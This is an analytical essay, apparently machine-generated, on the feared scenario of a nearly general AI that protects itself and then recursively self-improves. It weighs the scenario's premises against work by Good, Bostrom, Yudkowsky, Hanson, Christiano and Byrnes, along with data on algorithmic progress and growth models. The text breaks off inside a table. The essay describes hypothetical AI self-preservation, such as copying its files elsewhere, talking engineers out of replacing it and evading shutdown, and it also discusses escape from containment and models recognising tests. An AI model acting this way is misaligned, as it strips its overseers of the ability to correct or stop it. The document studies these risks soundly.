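# The feared worst case of recursive self-improvement: a nearly general AI that protects itself

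## The scenario, its premises and where they come from

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. AI safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, have long argued about how fast this could happen and whether people could stay in control of it. One of the scenarios they have feared most begins with a nearly general system, which does most intellectual work about as well as a skilled human but cannot yet improve its own design unaided. The system already resists shutdown. A single further discovery then lets it improve itself repeatedly.

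In this scenario, a company runs a system that writes software, designs experiments and does most office work. Now and then the system takes steps to stay in operation, for example by copying its files to another machine or talking an engineer out of replacing it. Nobody likes this, but the system is no smarter than its engineers, and they can shut it down. Then a change to the training method, perhaps one that the system itself proposed, removes the last obstacle to AI research without human researchers. The system builds a successor (an improved system, whether a new model or a modified version of the old one), and the successor builds another. Within weeks the engineers face a superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defines in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* as an intellect far smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. It still takes steps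 to stay in operation, and the engineers can no longer shut it down.

The story needs five separate claims to be true.

1. One discovery separates the nearly general system from recursive self-improvement. After it, no long programme of further research remains.
2. Improvement would then outrun human oversight, because the system would change faster than people could test it, understand it and agree on a response.
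3. The system acts to preserve itself. Self-preservation covers any behaviour that keeps a system running or keeps its goals unchanged, whatever produces that behaviour.
4. The system would use its power of self-improvement to that end, and would not leave the power idle.
5. Confinement would fail. Containment means keeping a system's effects within the computers and permissions that its operators have given it, and the claim is that operators could not keep this up against a system that had improved itself so far.

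The scenario can be no more likely than the least likely of its premises. If each of the five had an even chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance of all five being true would be about 3 per cent. But the premises are not independent. A system that improves fast enough to satisfy premise 2 is harder to confine for the same reason, so anyone who accepts premise 2 should find premise 5 easier to accept.

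Rejecting the scenario also does not show that advanced AI is safe. Salib (2026), who argues against premise 4 in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, grants that people might build a dangerous superintelligence without help from AI. *Levels of AI Self-Improvement* raises the possibility that small gains in hardware, learning and code could add up to a mild form of superintelligence without recursion, even if each runs into diminishing returns.

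### Why people fear the combination more than its parts

Engineers could probably cope with the problem each premise describes if it arose alone. If a system of ordinary ability resists shutdown, its owners can retrain it or cut its power. If a system improves itself quickly but doesn't protect itself, they can still stop it and start again.

In the scenario, the system has a motive to protect itself before it becomes powerful. If the power came first, people would have time to study the system and change it before the motive appeared. Here they have no such interval, because by the time the system can redesign itself, it already has a reason to do so in ways that people cannot undo. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, counts among the dangers of recursive self-improvement that a single unaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all the AIs that come after it. (An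 unaligned or misaligned system pursues aims that its developers did not intend.) One advantage of the early motive is that researchers can observe a system protecting itself while it is still weak, and what they learn is valuable if it still holds after the system has improved.

It may well not hold. Suppose a laboratory finds that its system tries to evade shutdown in one trial out of fifty, and every attempt fails. Those failures reflect the system's current skills and are a poor guide to how it would fare with skills it has yet to acquire. The rate of attempts could also change once a successor can work out which situations are tests. When capability grows in small steps, each generation of systems gives some warning about the next. Ord argues that larger jumps between releases would remove that warning, because society would never get to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful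 systems.

Nobody could correct a mistake either. Bostrom (2014) argues in *Superintelligence* that humanity will probably get only one attempt, because an unfriendly superintelligence would stop people from replacing it or changing its preferences. Engineers made bridges and aircraft safe partly by studying the ones that failed, but that method only works if people can still act after a failure. Bostrom's argument depends on both premises 3 and 5, because people could try again if the superintelligence did nothing to protect itself or if its operators could still confine it.

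The neuroscientist Christof Koch reviewed Bostrom's book in the Scientific American article *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* He argued that the danger comes from a system's ultimate goals rather than its intelligence. Even a narrow AI could start a war, he thought, if it were built to maximise return on investment at any cost.

Writers disagree about whether this scenario is the worst case. Some rank a future of vast suffering as worse than extinction, and others think humans are more likely than an AI to seize power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a challenge alongside a takeover by AI.

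### Wide and strict senses of recursive self-improvement

Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" very broadly. The term applies whether humans still do almost all the work or AI does all of it, whether systems edit their own files or build entirely new systems, and whether progress explodes or soon fizzles out. In this sense, recursive self-improvement is already under way. Ord's examples include an AI that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, an operation central to AI training. Under this definition, Premise 1 would make no sense, because no discovery could separate a system from something that has already started.

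The scenario needs a stricter sense, in which no human does the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, attribute one such definition to Favaro and Clark, who required a technology to have fully automated the process of its own improvement. Cunningham and colleagues find the usage so inconsistent that they define four other terms and work with those:

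| Term | Meaning in Cunningham and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Feedback loop | A system's outputs today become its inputs tomorrow |
| R&D automatability | AI can autonomously make improvements at least as good as human researchers make, at equal cost |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI progress speeds up with no growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs |
| Intelligence explosion | AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time |

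The difference between the second row and the third matters most for the scenario. Even with AI doing all the research, progress could slow down if each new idea were harder to find than the last. Roman Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, gives an example of a repeated process whose gains run out. A program that rewrites other programs to make them faster is run on its own code. The first pass might make it 20 per cent faster and the second 3 per cent, and after a few more passes there is no gain. Recursive self-improvement, as Yampolskiy uses the term, requires a system to get better at improving itself. Inventing a faster type of memory would qualify, but buying more memory would not.

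Few people who speak of an intelligence explosion mean it as literally as the last row of the table. Situational Awareness' *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* describes a decade of algorithmic progress compressed into a year or less, and the common meaning is close to that: an AI-driven acceleration that packs years of AI progress into months or less. The literal meaning comes from a simple equation,

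$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^p,$$

where $A$ is a system's capability, $k$ is a constant and $p$, the growth exponent, expresses how strongly capability feeds its own growth. (Ord writes the exponent as $r$, a letter that other papers keep for the returns to research effort, meaning how far research output keeps pace as ideas get harder to find.) If $p$ equals 1, capability grows exponentially. If $p$ is less than 1, growth falls behind any exponential, and if $p$ is greater than 1 the curve shoots up to a vertical asymptote at a definite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects real capability to become infinite. The usual view is that something outside the equation would intervene first, possibly after an enormous rise.

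Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. A fast takeoff lasts days to months and a slow one years or more. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom uses different ranges, with a fast takeoff lasting only minutes to days. One possible cause of a fast takeoff is an overhang, meaning available computing power or data that a new discovery could immediately put to use.

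### Three meanings of an "instinct" for self-preservation

People often describe premise 3 as a capable AI having an instinct to survive. This can mean several things, which lead to different predictions.

A system might value its continued existence as an end in itself, as animals appear to. It would then resist shutdown even when shutdown served all its other goals. Evolution explains this drive in animals, but an AI has no such history, so anyone who thinks an AI might have the drive needs another explanation for it.

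An AI might instead protect itself as a means of carrying out its task, since with almost any task, an agent that stops running can do nothing more for it. Instrumental convergence is the claim that, for reasons like this, agents with very different goals will share intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. An agent that protects itself only for this reason would accept shutdown if a successor were going to pursue the same goal at least as well.

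Self-protection might also be a habit. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of people and fictional machines that fight to stay alive, and later training may reward a model for pushing past every obstacle to finish a task. A model could reproduce the pattern when a situation resembles those stories or tasks, with no stable goal behind it. Such a habit would probably be inconsistent and depend on how an experimenter words the prompt. Developers might be able to train it away, and it would not necessarily grow stronger as models become more capable.

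Any of these would satisfy premise 3 if the behaviour were strong and steady enough. Premise 4 depends more on which one is true. A system that cares about its own survival has reason to distrust a successor that will replace it, while a system that cares about some outcome in the world can welcome any successor that shares its aim. A habit of avoiding shutdown gives a system no reason to seek improvement. If a model evades shutdown in an experiment, the behaviour alone does not show which explanation is right.

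### Where the premises come from

The scenario combines ideas of different ages. Worry about the off switch came early. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes Alan Turing's 1951 suggestion that people might keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Turing added that the species should feel humbled all the same. In 1954 Fredric Brown published a very short story, which Koch retells in his review, about a newly connected supercomputer that strikes down the man who reaches for its switch and fuses the switch shut.

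The idea of an intelligence explosion came from the mathematician Irving John Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that a capable enough machine could start designing a better one, and that the result would be utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. The well-known version of the argument is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which some writers cite as Good (1966). The paper defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines, and "unquestionably" an intelligence explosion would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need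 ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Gizmodo complains that quotations almost always leave out that proviso, and Yampolskiy's ends just before it. The omission makes Good seem to promise that the machine will solve everything, when his promise depends on the machine cooperating in its own control, which premises 3 and 5 rule out. Good was not simply a pessimist either, since he opens his paper by tying human survival to the early construction of such a machine.

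Good's "unquestionably" was too strong because, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or part of the feedback loop becomes a bottleneck. More relevant to premise 1, his argument starts from a machine already far above human level and does not explain how a nearly general system would get there. Two of his contemporaries had the idea of a threshold. Yampolskiy quotes John von Neumann on a critical size, below which automata produce only simpler automata and above which the process can become explosive. He also quotes Marvin Minsky on a rapid evolution that begins once programs can truly improve themselves. Neither ties the threshold to a single discovery in these passages.

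In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed "seed AI", his term for a system that starts recursive self-improvement by rewriting its own source code. Cunningham and colleagues credit him with popularising the phrase "recursive self-improvement" and think he may have coined it. He wrote mainly about how to design an AI with benevolent goals, so he was treating Good's proviso as an engineering problem. The Singularity Institute, which published the work, worked on the same problem. Its aim, according to *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, was to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. Premise 3 comes mainly from Stephen Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that AI systems with very different goals would tend to have the same basic drives, including self-protection.

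The idea of a single missing discovery appears in Bostrom's 2014 book. He writes that if programmers go a long time without finding one key insight, an AI might jump from below human level to far above it when the insight arrives. He offers this as one situation among several, and says in the preface that his argument does not depend on a big breakthrough being near. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a university's map of the book's central argument, starts from other theses: that a seed superintelligence could bring the earth's resources under its control, that intelligence does not determine goals, and that instrumental convergence holds. None of these requires a missing insight, but a missing insight would make the jump sudden, and the scenario is so hard to prepare for because there would be no warning.

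## The case for a sudden jump after one discovery

Bostrom's claim that a late insight could carry an AI from below human level to far above it rests on a relation that the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* sets out:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power is the effort that people and machines put into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort, so when it is high, a lot of work produces little improvement. The relation is true by definition, and it predicts nothing until someone specifies how the two quantities change as the system improves.

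At first human engineers supply nearly all the optimisation power. Bostrom gives the name "crossover" to the point after which the system's own work drives most of its improvement. Beyond it, a smarter system is also a stronger researcher, and the simplest assumption is that optimisation power rises in proportion to intelligence. Let 1 be the system's level at crossover, and suppose that it is then improving at a rate of 100 per cent a year. What happens next depends on recalcitrance:

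| Time after crossover | Level if recalcitrance stays constant | Level if recalcitrance halves with each doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.6 | 2 |
| 9 months | 2.1 | 4 |
| 10.5 months | 2.4 | 8 |
| 12 months | 2.7 | no finite value |

If recalcitrance is constant, the system doubles about every eight months, which is exponential growth (a growth exponent $p$ of 1). If recalcitrance falls, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a single year (a $p$ of 2).

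Any steady fall in recalcitrance eventually produces a vertical asymptote, but it can be a long way off. If each doubling of intelligence lowers recalcitrance by only 7 per cent, the asymptote is ten years away, and intelligence after one year is 2.9, compared with 2.7 if recalcitrance were constant. Nobody could tell those two curves apart at the time. If recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence, growth is linear, and intelligence takes ten years to reach 11.

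So growth without bound isn't the same as a sudden jump. Premise 1 requires a sudden drop in recalcitrance, which doesn't require feedback. Suppose a team works at a steady pace and a discovery makes the problem a hundred times easier. Progress that would have taken ten years now takes about five weeks, even if the team never grows and the system contributes nothing. Bostrom's late insight would be a drop of this kind.

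### A missing insight with everything else in place

A system might calculate far faster than a brain and remember most of what people have written, but be unable to carry the lessons of one long project over to the next. That one gap would limit its general ability. Once researchers closed it, nothing would keep the system at human level, because its other abilities were already above that level. One participant in the reading group concluded that when a machine's quality of thought equals a person's, the machine will already be more capable than a person.

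An overhang of computing power makes the jump bigger. Suppose a laboratory has been running its weak system on 100,000 processors, and the discovery lets one processor run an artificial researcher of ordinary human skill. The laboratory has 100,000 researchers that day, without buying anything, and may be past the crossover. Bostrom also describes an overhang of content: a machine that had just learned to read with understanding could take in the internet very quickly.

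The host of the reading group didn't believe in these overhangs. He or she saw no reason why a machine would reach human level without first reading the internet, since reading would have helped it at every earlier stage. The same applies to cheap hardware. Developers use whatever helps as soon as it helps, so the easy gains should be gone by the time they matter. One possible answer is that a sub-human system can't use the material until it crosses some threshold, but then the threshold needs an explanation, which the overhang doesn't provide. The host was equally unconvinced by the idea of a last insight. It is conceivable, but such insights seem to be rare on a large scale, and one could make the same claim about any unfinished project.

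Events have favoured the host on content, since developers trained language models on a large part of the internet's text well before any of those models had a skilled human's general ability. They have not favoured the host on hardware, because firms have built enormous data centres for language models, and that hardware would already be available to anyone who found an algorithm that needed much less computation. Today's hardware overhang, if there is one, exists because the present method needs so much computation.

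### Chain reactions and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky compares self-improving AI to the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. *Why AI may not foom* quotes Yudkowsky's account of how the reactor worked. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons. Some escape from the pile, and others split more atoms, which release more neutrons. The multiplication factor, $k$, is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next round. If $k$ is 0.9994, one neutron leads to a total of about 1,700 before the reaction dies out. If $k$ is 1.0006, the reaction keeps growing until something intervenes.

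Those figures are roughly Fermi's own. In his 2008 blog post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky recounts that the pile reached a neutron multiplication factor of 1.0006, and that the neutron intensity then doubled every two minutes. Fermi kept it running for twenty-eight minutes, so the intensity doubled fourteen times and rose more than 16,000-fold. Fermi expected this because he had done the calculation, but it would have badly surprised someone who assumed that 57 layers of uranium would behave much like 56.

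For AI, $k$ would be the number of further improvements that each improvement lets the system find. While $k$ is below 1, each advance helps a little, but the chain of improvements dies out. Once $k$ rises above 1, the chain sustains itself, and no one could predict this from a long record of modest results below the threshold.

Yudkowsky calls the analogy inexact, and it fits premise 1 poorly because Fermi's team crossed the threshold without a new discovery, by adding a fifty-seventh layer to a pile whose physics they already understood. The comparison supports well the idea that steady work can produce an abrupt change, but premise 1 is about a single missing insight. Crossing a threshold also doesn't determine how fast growth is afterward. Fermi's reaction doubled every two minutes, which left him time to watch his instruments and shut it down, and an AI doubling time of two years would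 leave people much more time.

Yudkowsky's argument from evolution bears more directly on the missing insight. Humans and chimpanzees differ little genetically and have brains made of much the same parts, yet only humans build reactors. In *New report*, an outline of his 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he adds that most of the difference between modern humans and *Australopithecus*, an early relative with a much smaller brain, probably came from improved "software". If a few changes by blind evolution had such an effect, a few changes to a nearly general system might do the same.

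But the paper also considers a rival explanation, that humans owe much of their lead over chimpanzees to a one-time gain, the ability to accumulate knowledge over generations. People with modern brains lived for tens of thousands of years without farming or physics. If accumulated culture explains most of the lead, the chimpanzee comparison is a much weaker argument, because language models learn from the written part of that culture from the start. They've already had that gain, and the comparison gives no reason to expect another of the same size.

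Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the best-known recent statement of the wider fear, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in 2025. They think AI could cross thresholds that nobody can locate beforehand, but their case for disaster doesn't depend on a sudden jump. In their illustrative story, the AI puts off improving itself.

### Byrnes's undiscovered algorithm

Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) is the fullest recent defence of "foom", slang for an AI's sudden leap to superintelligence. Byrnes, a safety researcher who works on brain-like AI, doubts that language models will ever reach superintelligence, however much developers enlarge or train them. He expects it to come from a different kind of learning algorithm, not yet discovered, which he calls a "simple(ish) core of intelligence".

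His evidence that it exists is the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain. The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units with roughly six layers each, and Byrnes thinks they all run more or less the same learning procedure. The whole design has to fit into a small genome. Without any change to that design, people learned to do industrial design, fly aircraft and run companies. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories of how the cortex works, but no one can turn any of them into a program with the cortex's abilities. Byrnes concludes that an important idea about learning is still missing.

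Once the new method does anything impressive at all, Byrnes expects it to need between 0 and 30 person-years of further research to reach superintelligence. The forecast *AI 2027* allows millions of person-years for the same progress. Byrnes expects that progress to take two years at most, and he doesn't rule out a single training run that produces the first impressive result and reaches superintelligence in the same week. He thinks a machine of human ability and speed would need about one consumer graphics card, even for its training. He puts the discovery "probably" 5 to 25 years away.

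Byrnes thinks so little work would be needed because a brain-like system would learn differently from a language model. A language model learns by imitating human text, so it quickly reaches what people know and, in his view, stops there. A brain-like system would have to start from nothing, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did, and whatever let it reach human understanding would let it go further. If its builders got stuck, they could look for tricks in 100,000 existing papers on the brain, a "neuroscience overhang" that becomes useful once somebody understands the main idea.

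In Bostrom's terms, Byrnes expects low recalcitrance, and his argument doesn't require a rise in optimisation power. Recursive self-improvement would only shorten an already short period. In his version, the dangerous system is new, and it stays obscure and unimpressive until just before the end of that period. It uses a different technology from the nearly general systems that researchers have been watching for resistance to shutdown, so they could learn little about it from how those systems behave.

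Readers of the essay objected to the person-years figure in particular. One long reply points out that the central ideas of modern language models would also fit into a thirty-page guide, yet turning them into working systems took years. It predicts that a weak version of the new method would come first, and that developers would combine it with language models and imitation of human data, so the result would join the existing trend. The reply also disputes the AlphaZero comparison. Chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the human range, and the reply estimates that AlphaZero itself needed 30 to 300 times more computing to get from a skilled player's level to a strongly superhuman one. It expects that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a graphics card, someone would use a cruder version of the method on a huge cluster to automate large parts of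 AI research.

Other commenters on *Foom & Doom 1* questioned the idea of a simple core algorithm. They pointed out that researchers have invented several alternatives to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and that these match it without doing much better, which suggests that they all face the same limit. Another reader answered that the limit may come from the general approach these designs share, in which case it isn't evidence against a very different one. That seems right, but the simple core remains a possibility that no experiment has yet supported. The cortex shows that some algorithm can do what people do, but not that the algorithm is simple or that the last part of finding it is quick.

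### Hanson's objection, and the replies

The economist Robin Hanson had been arguing against this kind of jump since 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which he and Yudkowsky debated it. Hanson asks the reader to imagine a company, UberTool, whose tools are good for improving one another. The company keeps every improvement to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He then asks what would persuade an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

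His test case is Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer who came closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a set of rapidly improving tools, and he had a fairly detailed idea of what they would look like. By 1968 his team was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an astonished audience. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. It had never become radically productive, even at improving its own tools.

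Hanson doubts that a glimpse of today's software would have helped Engelbart much. Tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. If intelligence is like this, no single insight will complete it, and finding one missing piece improves the whole by only about a thousandth. Information also leaks and competitors copy what works, so the firm that found the piece doesn't stay ahead for long. Hanson thinks such leaks are the main reason that no single group of farmers or industrialists displaced all its rivals, as the earliest form of life on Earth apparently did.

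Yudkowsky's reply depends on what he calls recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its input. *Superintelligence 6* illustrates this with arithmetic. If Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster, and its staff spend 0.5 per cent of their hours searching, they save 0.05 per cent of their time, and the next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast. The mouse helped Engelbart's programmers about that much, and they still had to design the next mouse themselves. An AI that did the research itself would put nearly all of its gains back into that research.

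This is a good answer to the Engelbart example, but it doesn't establish premise 1. The strong loop starts only when the system can do most of the research, and reaching that point may take Hanson's thousands of small insights. Yudkowsky has explained why progress could be fast after the crossover, but he hasn't shown that a single step leads to it.

Some of Hanson's views have dated, including his expectation that the first human-level machines would be uploaded human brains. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes his side of the debate as having passed to Paul Christiano, who revived and extended the arguments in 2018. As Byrnes reports it, Christiano's objection is that developers can use speed, scale and copying before a machine reaches human level, to make up for its other weaknesses, so these advantages won't all arrive at once afterwards. Byrnes answers that this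 can't be true of every ingredient. He argues that gradual progress requires some shortcoming that is slow to fix, one that lets a system do impressive work but keeps it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments. He can't think what that would be. Hanson would presumably answer that it is thousands of things. Byrnes rejects that answer because he believes in the simple core, so the two sides now disagree about what intelligence is made of rather than about takeoff itself.

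### How lumpy has progress been?

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for sudden jumps in several dozen technological trends and found that large ones are uncommon but do happen. The first nuclear weapons, for example, released far more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives. This history is some evidence that AI could jump too, but it isn't enough to estimate the odds, because the group went looking for jumps instead of sampling technologies at random, and because a jump in one measure of a technology doesn't always mean a jump in what people can do with it.

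Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare where there is a lot of money to be made. His exceptions are wheeled suitcases, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. Nobody was spending billions a year to improve suitcases, and only the chain reaction is close in scale to a sudden jump in AI.

In AI, by an earlier estimate, better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated whether this gain came from many innovations or a few. They trained small models, undid one innovation at a time, and measured how much more computing the model needed to reach the same score. Most of the innovations reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. At the smallest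 scale, all the innovations they tested together gave a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7.

The move from the LSTM to the transformer differed from the other changes because its advantage grew with the amount of computing. The LSTM, which processes text one step at a time, was the standard design before the transformer appeared in 2017. The transformer needed about 8 times less computing than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. By extrapolation, the advantage was about 77 times at the training budgets of 2017 and 352 times at those of 2023. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, this change makes up 72 per cent of all the progress the researchers could reconstruct. A correction to the balance between model size and training data brings the figure to 88 per cent.

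By these estimates, one discovery, the transformer, brought a large gain at once, which fits badly with Hanson's picture of thousands of small pieces. On the logarithmic scale, about three quarters of the transformer's advantage in 2023 was already present at the training budgets of 2017. The rest, a further factor of between four and five, came over the next six years as firms bought more computers. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that much of what looked like a steady stream of new ideas was growth in computing, which made one old idea more and more effective.

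Their figures also allow a rough test of the overhang argument. Suppose that nobody had found the transformer until 2023, when that year's computers were already available. The discovery would then have had the same effect as multiplying computing power by about 350 overnight. Training budgets for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so the jump would have equalled about four years of ordinary growth in computing. That is a very big jump for one idea, and it would carry a system past the crossover if the system was already within about four years of it. The feared scenario does assume a system that is close. But a jump of this size would not turn an unimpressive program into a superintelligence, which is what Byrnes expects to happen.

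These numbers are uncertain. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and the factor of 352 is an extrapolation to vastly larger training runs that is sensitive to small errors in estimating how LSTMs scale. The total that Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct is 3,360, well short of 22,000. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that changing some of the assumptions behind such estimates can change them almost tenfold. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes argues that the usual figures for steady improvement agree only by coincidence, because they measure different things. He also thinks that any long run of gains so far has come from language models' dependence on data and computing, which a brain-like system wouldn't share. If he is right, no study of language models can be evidence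 for or against his prediction.

Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists about half a dozen landmarks in AI, from the neural networks of the 1950s, through the transformer, to the models of 2024 that reason step by step before answering. Alexander is replying to people who are reassured that AI still needs a new paradigm, and he asks how much of a new paradigm it needs. The last three landmarks arrived in 2017, 2022 and 2024, which suggests that another could come within a few years. The list gives less support to the idea that the next one will be the last, because each earlier discovery removed one obstacle and brought researchers up against another.

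Between landmarks, progress looks much more like what Hanson described. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined model designs and training texts from each year between 2019 and 2025 and compared the results. Better data had made training 12 times more efficient, while better model designs had made it 3.7 times more efficient. The data improved because people collected more of it and found better ways to filter it, with no single breakthrough. The study begins after the transformer, so it can't contradict the finding about 2017. It too used small models, for which clean data probably matters more than for large ones. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could find many of these data improvements simply by running experiments. If he is right, AI could speed up its own development through many small gains, without needing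 a final discovery.

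## The case for a fast feedback loop without a single discovery

Small gains might be enough for a fast takeoff. If each gain makes automated researchers more numerous or more capable, ordinary research could keep speeding up until nobody could follow it. People who hold this view reject premise 1 but still expect most of the danger.

Paul Christiano made the best-known case for a gradual takeoff in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI first. That weaker AI would already bring nearly as much economic growth and military power as the stronger one could. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano admits that he doesn't feel he really understands the opposing view.

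Christiano calls a takeoff slow, as AI Impacts quotes him, if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. The world economy now grows at about 3 per cent a year and takes more than twenty years to double, so even this "slow" takeoff would be faster than any boom on record. Bostrom reserves "slow" for a takeoff that lasts decades or centuries, and would probably call Christiano's version moderate.

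One heading in Christiano's essay, which he and Yudkowsky later debated passage by passage, is "Slower takeoff means faster progress". He means that if weak AI systems speed up research and the economy, the world starts changing sooner than it would if little happened until the final breakthrough.

Tom Davidson later estimated how long such a path would take. According to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he expected about three years between AI that can do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman systems following within another year. The essay compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous but still dangerous.

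Davidson's model included growth in hardware. He and Daniel Eth then examined what would happen if hardware stopped growing on the day AI took over all AI research. Their paper, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), concludes that better software alone might be enough for a fast feedback loop, and that the argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump in capabilities. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes the same case with more recent evidence. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern neural networks. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, notes that they also include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and a co-founder of Anthropic, Jack Clark. Davidson and Eth are authors too, so the two works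 aren't independent checks on each other.

### Millions of artificial researchers

Training a large model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that has finished training can use the same processors to run a huge number of copies. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could do the daily work of between 2 million and 200 million researchers, compared with the thousands that the leading companies now employ. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in attempts lasting up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million, and the range allows for a tenfold error in either direction.

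This assumes that an AI with an expert's ability will cost about as much to run as today's models, but the first one may cost much more. Forethought considers a system that has to think for thousands of seconds to do as much useful work as an expert does in one. Ten million copies of it would do only as much work as a few thousand experts. The company could still expect that number to rise quickly, because researchers keep finding ways to run the same model on less computing power.

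A larger workforce speeds up research, but research doesn't necessarily keep accelerating, because ideas also get harder to find. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same hardware runs two AIs. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. The two AIs need three months to write their six papers, and the four AIs that follow need four and a half months to write their 18. Progress slows because each doubling takes longer than the last, even though the workforce doubles every time.

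Now suppose that each doubling takes only 50 per cent more papers than the last. The doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, about 1.1 months and so on, and the infinite series adds up to eight months. Ideas still get harder to find, but progress accelerates because the number of AIs writing papers doubles each time, which is faster than the number of papers needed grows.

### The growth equation

Economists have an equation for this contest between more researchers and harder problems. It comes from a model of economic growth that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

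$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the quality of the software, $L$ is the amount of research labour and $\delta$ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra researchers help. At $\lambda = 1$, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and below 1 they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\beta > 0$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

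If the number of human researchers is fixed, $L$ is constant and the exponent on $A$ is $1 - \beta$, which is less than 1, so progress eventually becomes slower than any exponential. Jones's model produces exponential growth only if the number of researchers keeps rising, which is roughly what happened in the twentieth century.

Once AI does all the research, better software supplies more labour. Let $C$ be the computing power devoted to research, and let $A$ measure how efficiently the software turns computing power into research work. The labour available is then

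$$L = CA,$$

and putting this into Jones's equation gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta (CA)^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}.$$

If the company buys no more computers, $C$ is constant, and so is $\delta C^{\lambda}$. Call that constant $k$. The result is the simple growth equation $dA/dt = kA^p$, with a growth exponent of

$$p = 1 + \lambda - \beta.$$

So $p$ is greater than 1 exactly when $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$. This is the same condition as $r > 1$, because Chan and colleagues define $r$, the returns to research effort, as $\lambda/\beta$. But $p$ and $r$ are generally different numbers, related by $p - 1 = \beta(r - 1)$. If $r$ is 1.5 and $\beta$ is 1, $p$ is also 1.5, but if $\beta$ is only 0.2, $p$ is 1.1 and the acceleration is much gentler. You can therefore tell from $r$ alone whether progress would accelerate, but you also need $\beta$ to tell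 how sharply.

Suppose that $k$ is 1, that $A$ starts at 1, and that time is in years. For $p = 1.5$ the equation has the solution $1/\sqrt{A} = 1 - t/2$, and for $p = 0.5$ it has the solution $\sqrt{A} = 1 + t/2$. The doublings then take the following times:

| Rise in capability | Years if p = 0.5 | Years if p = 1 | Years if p = 1.5 |
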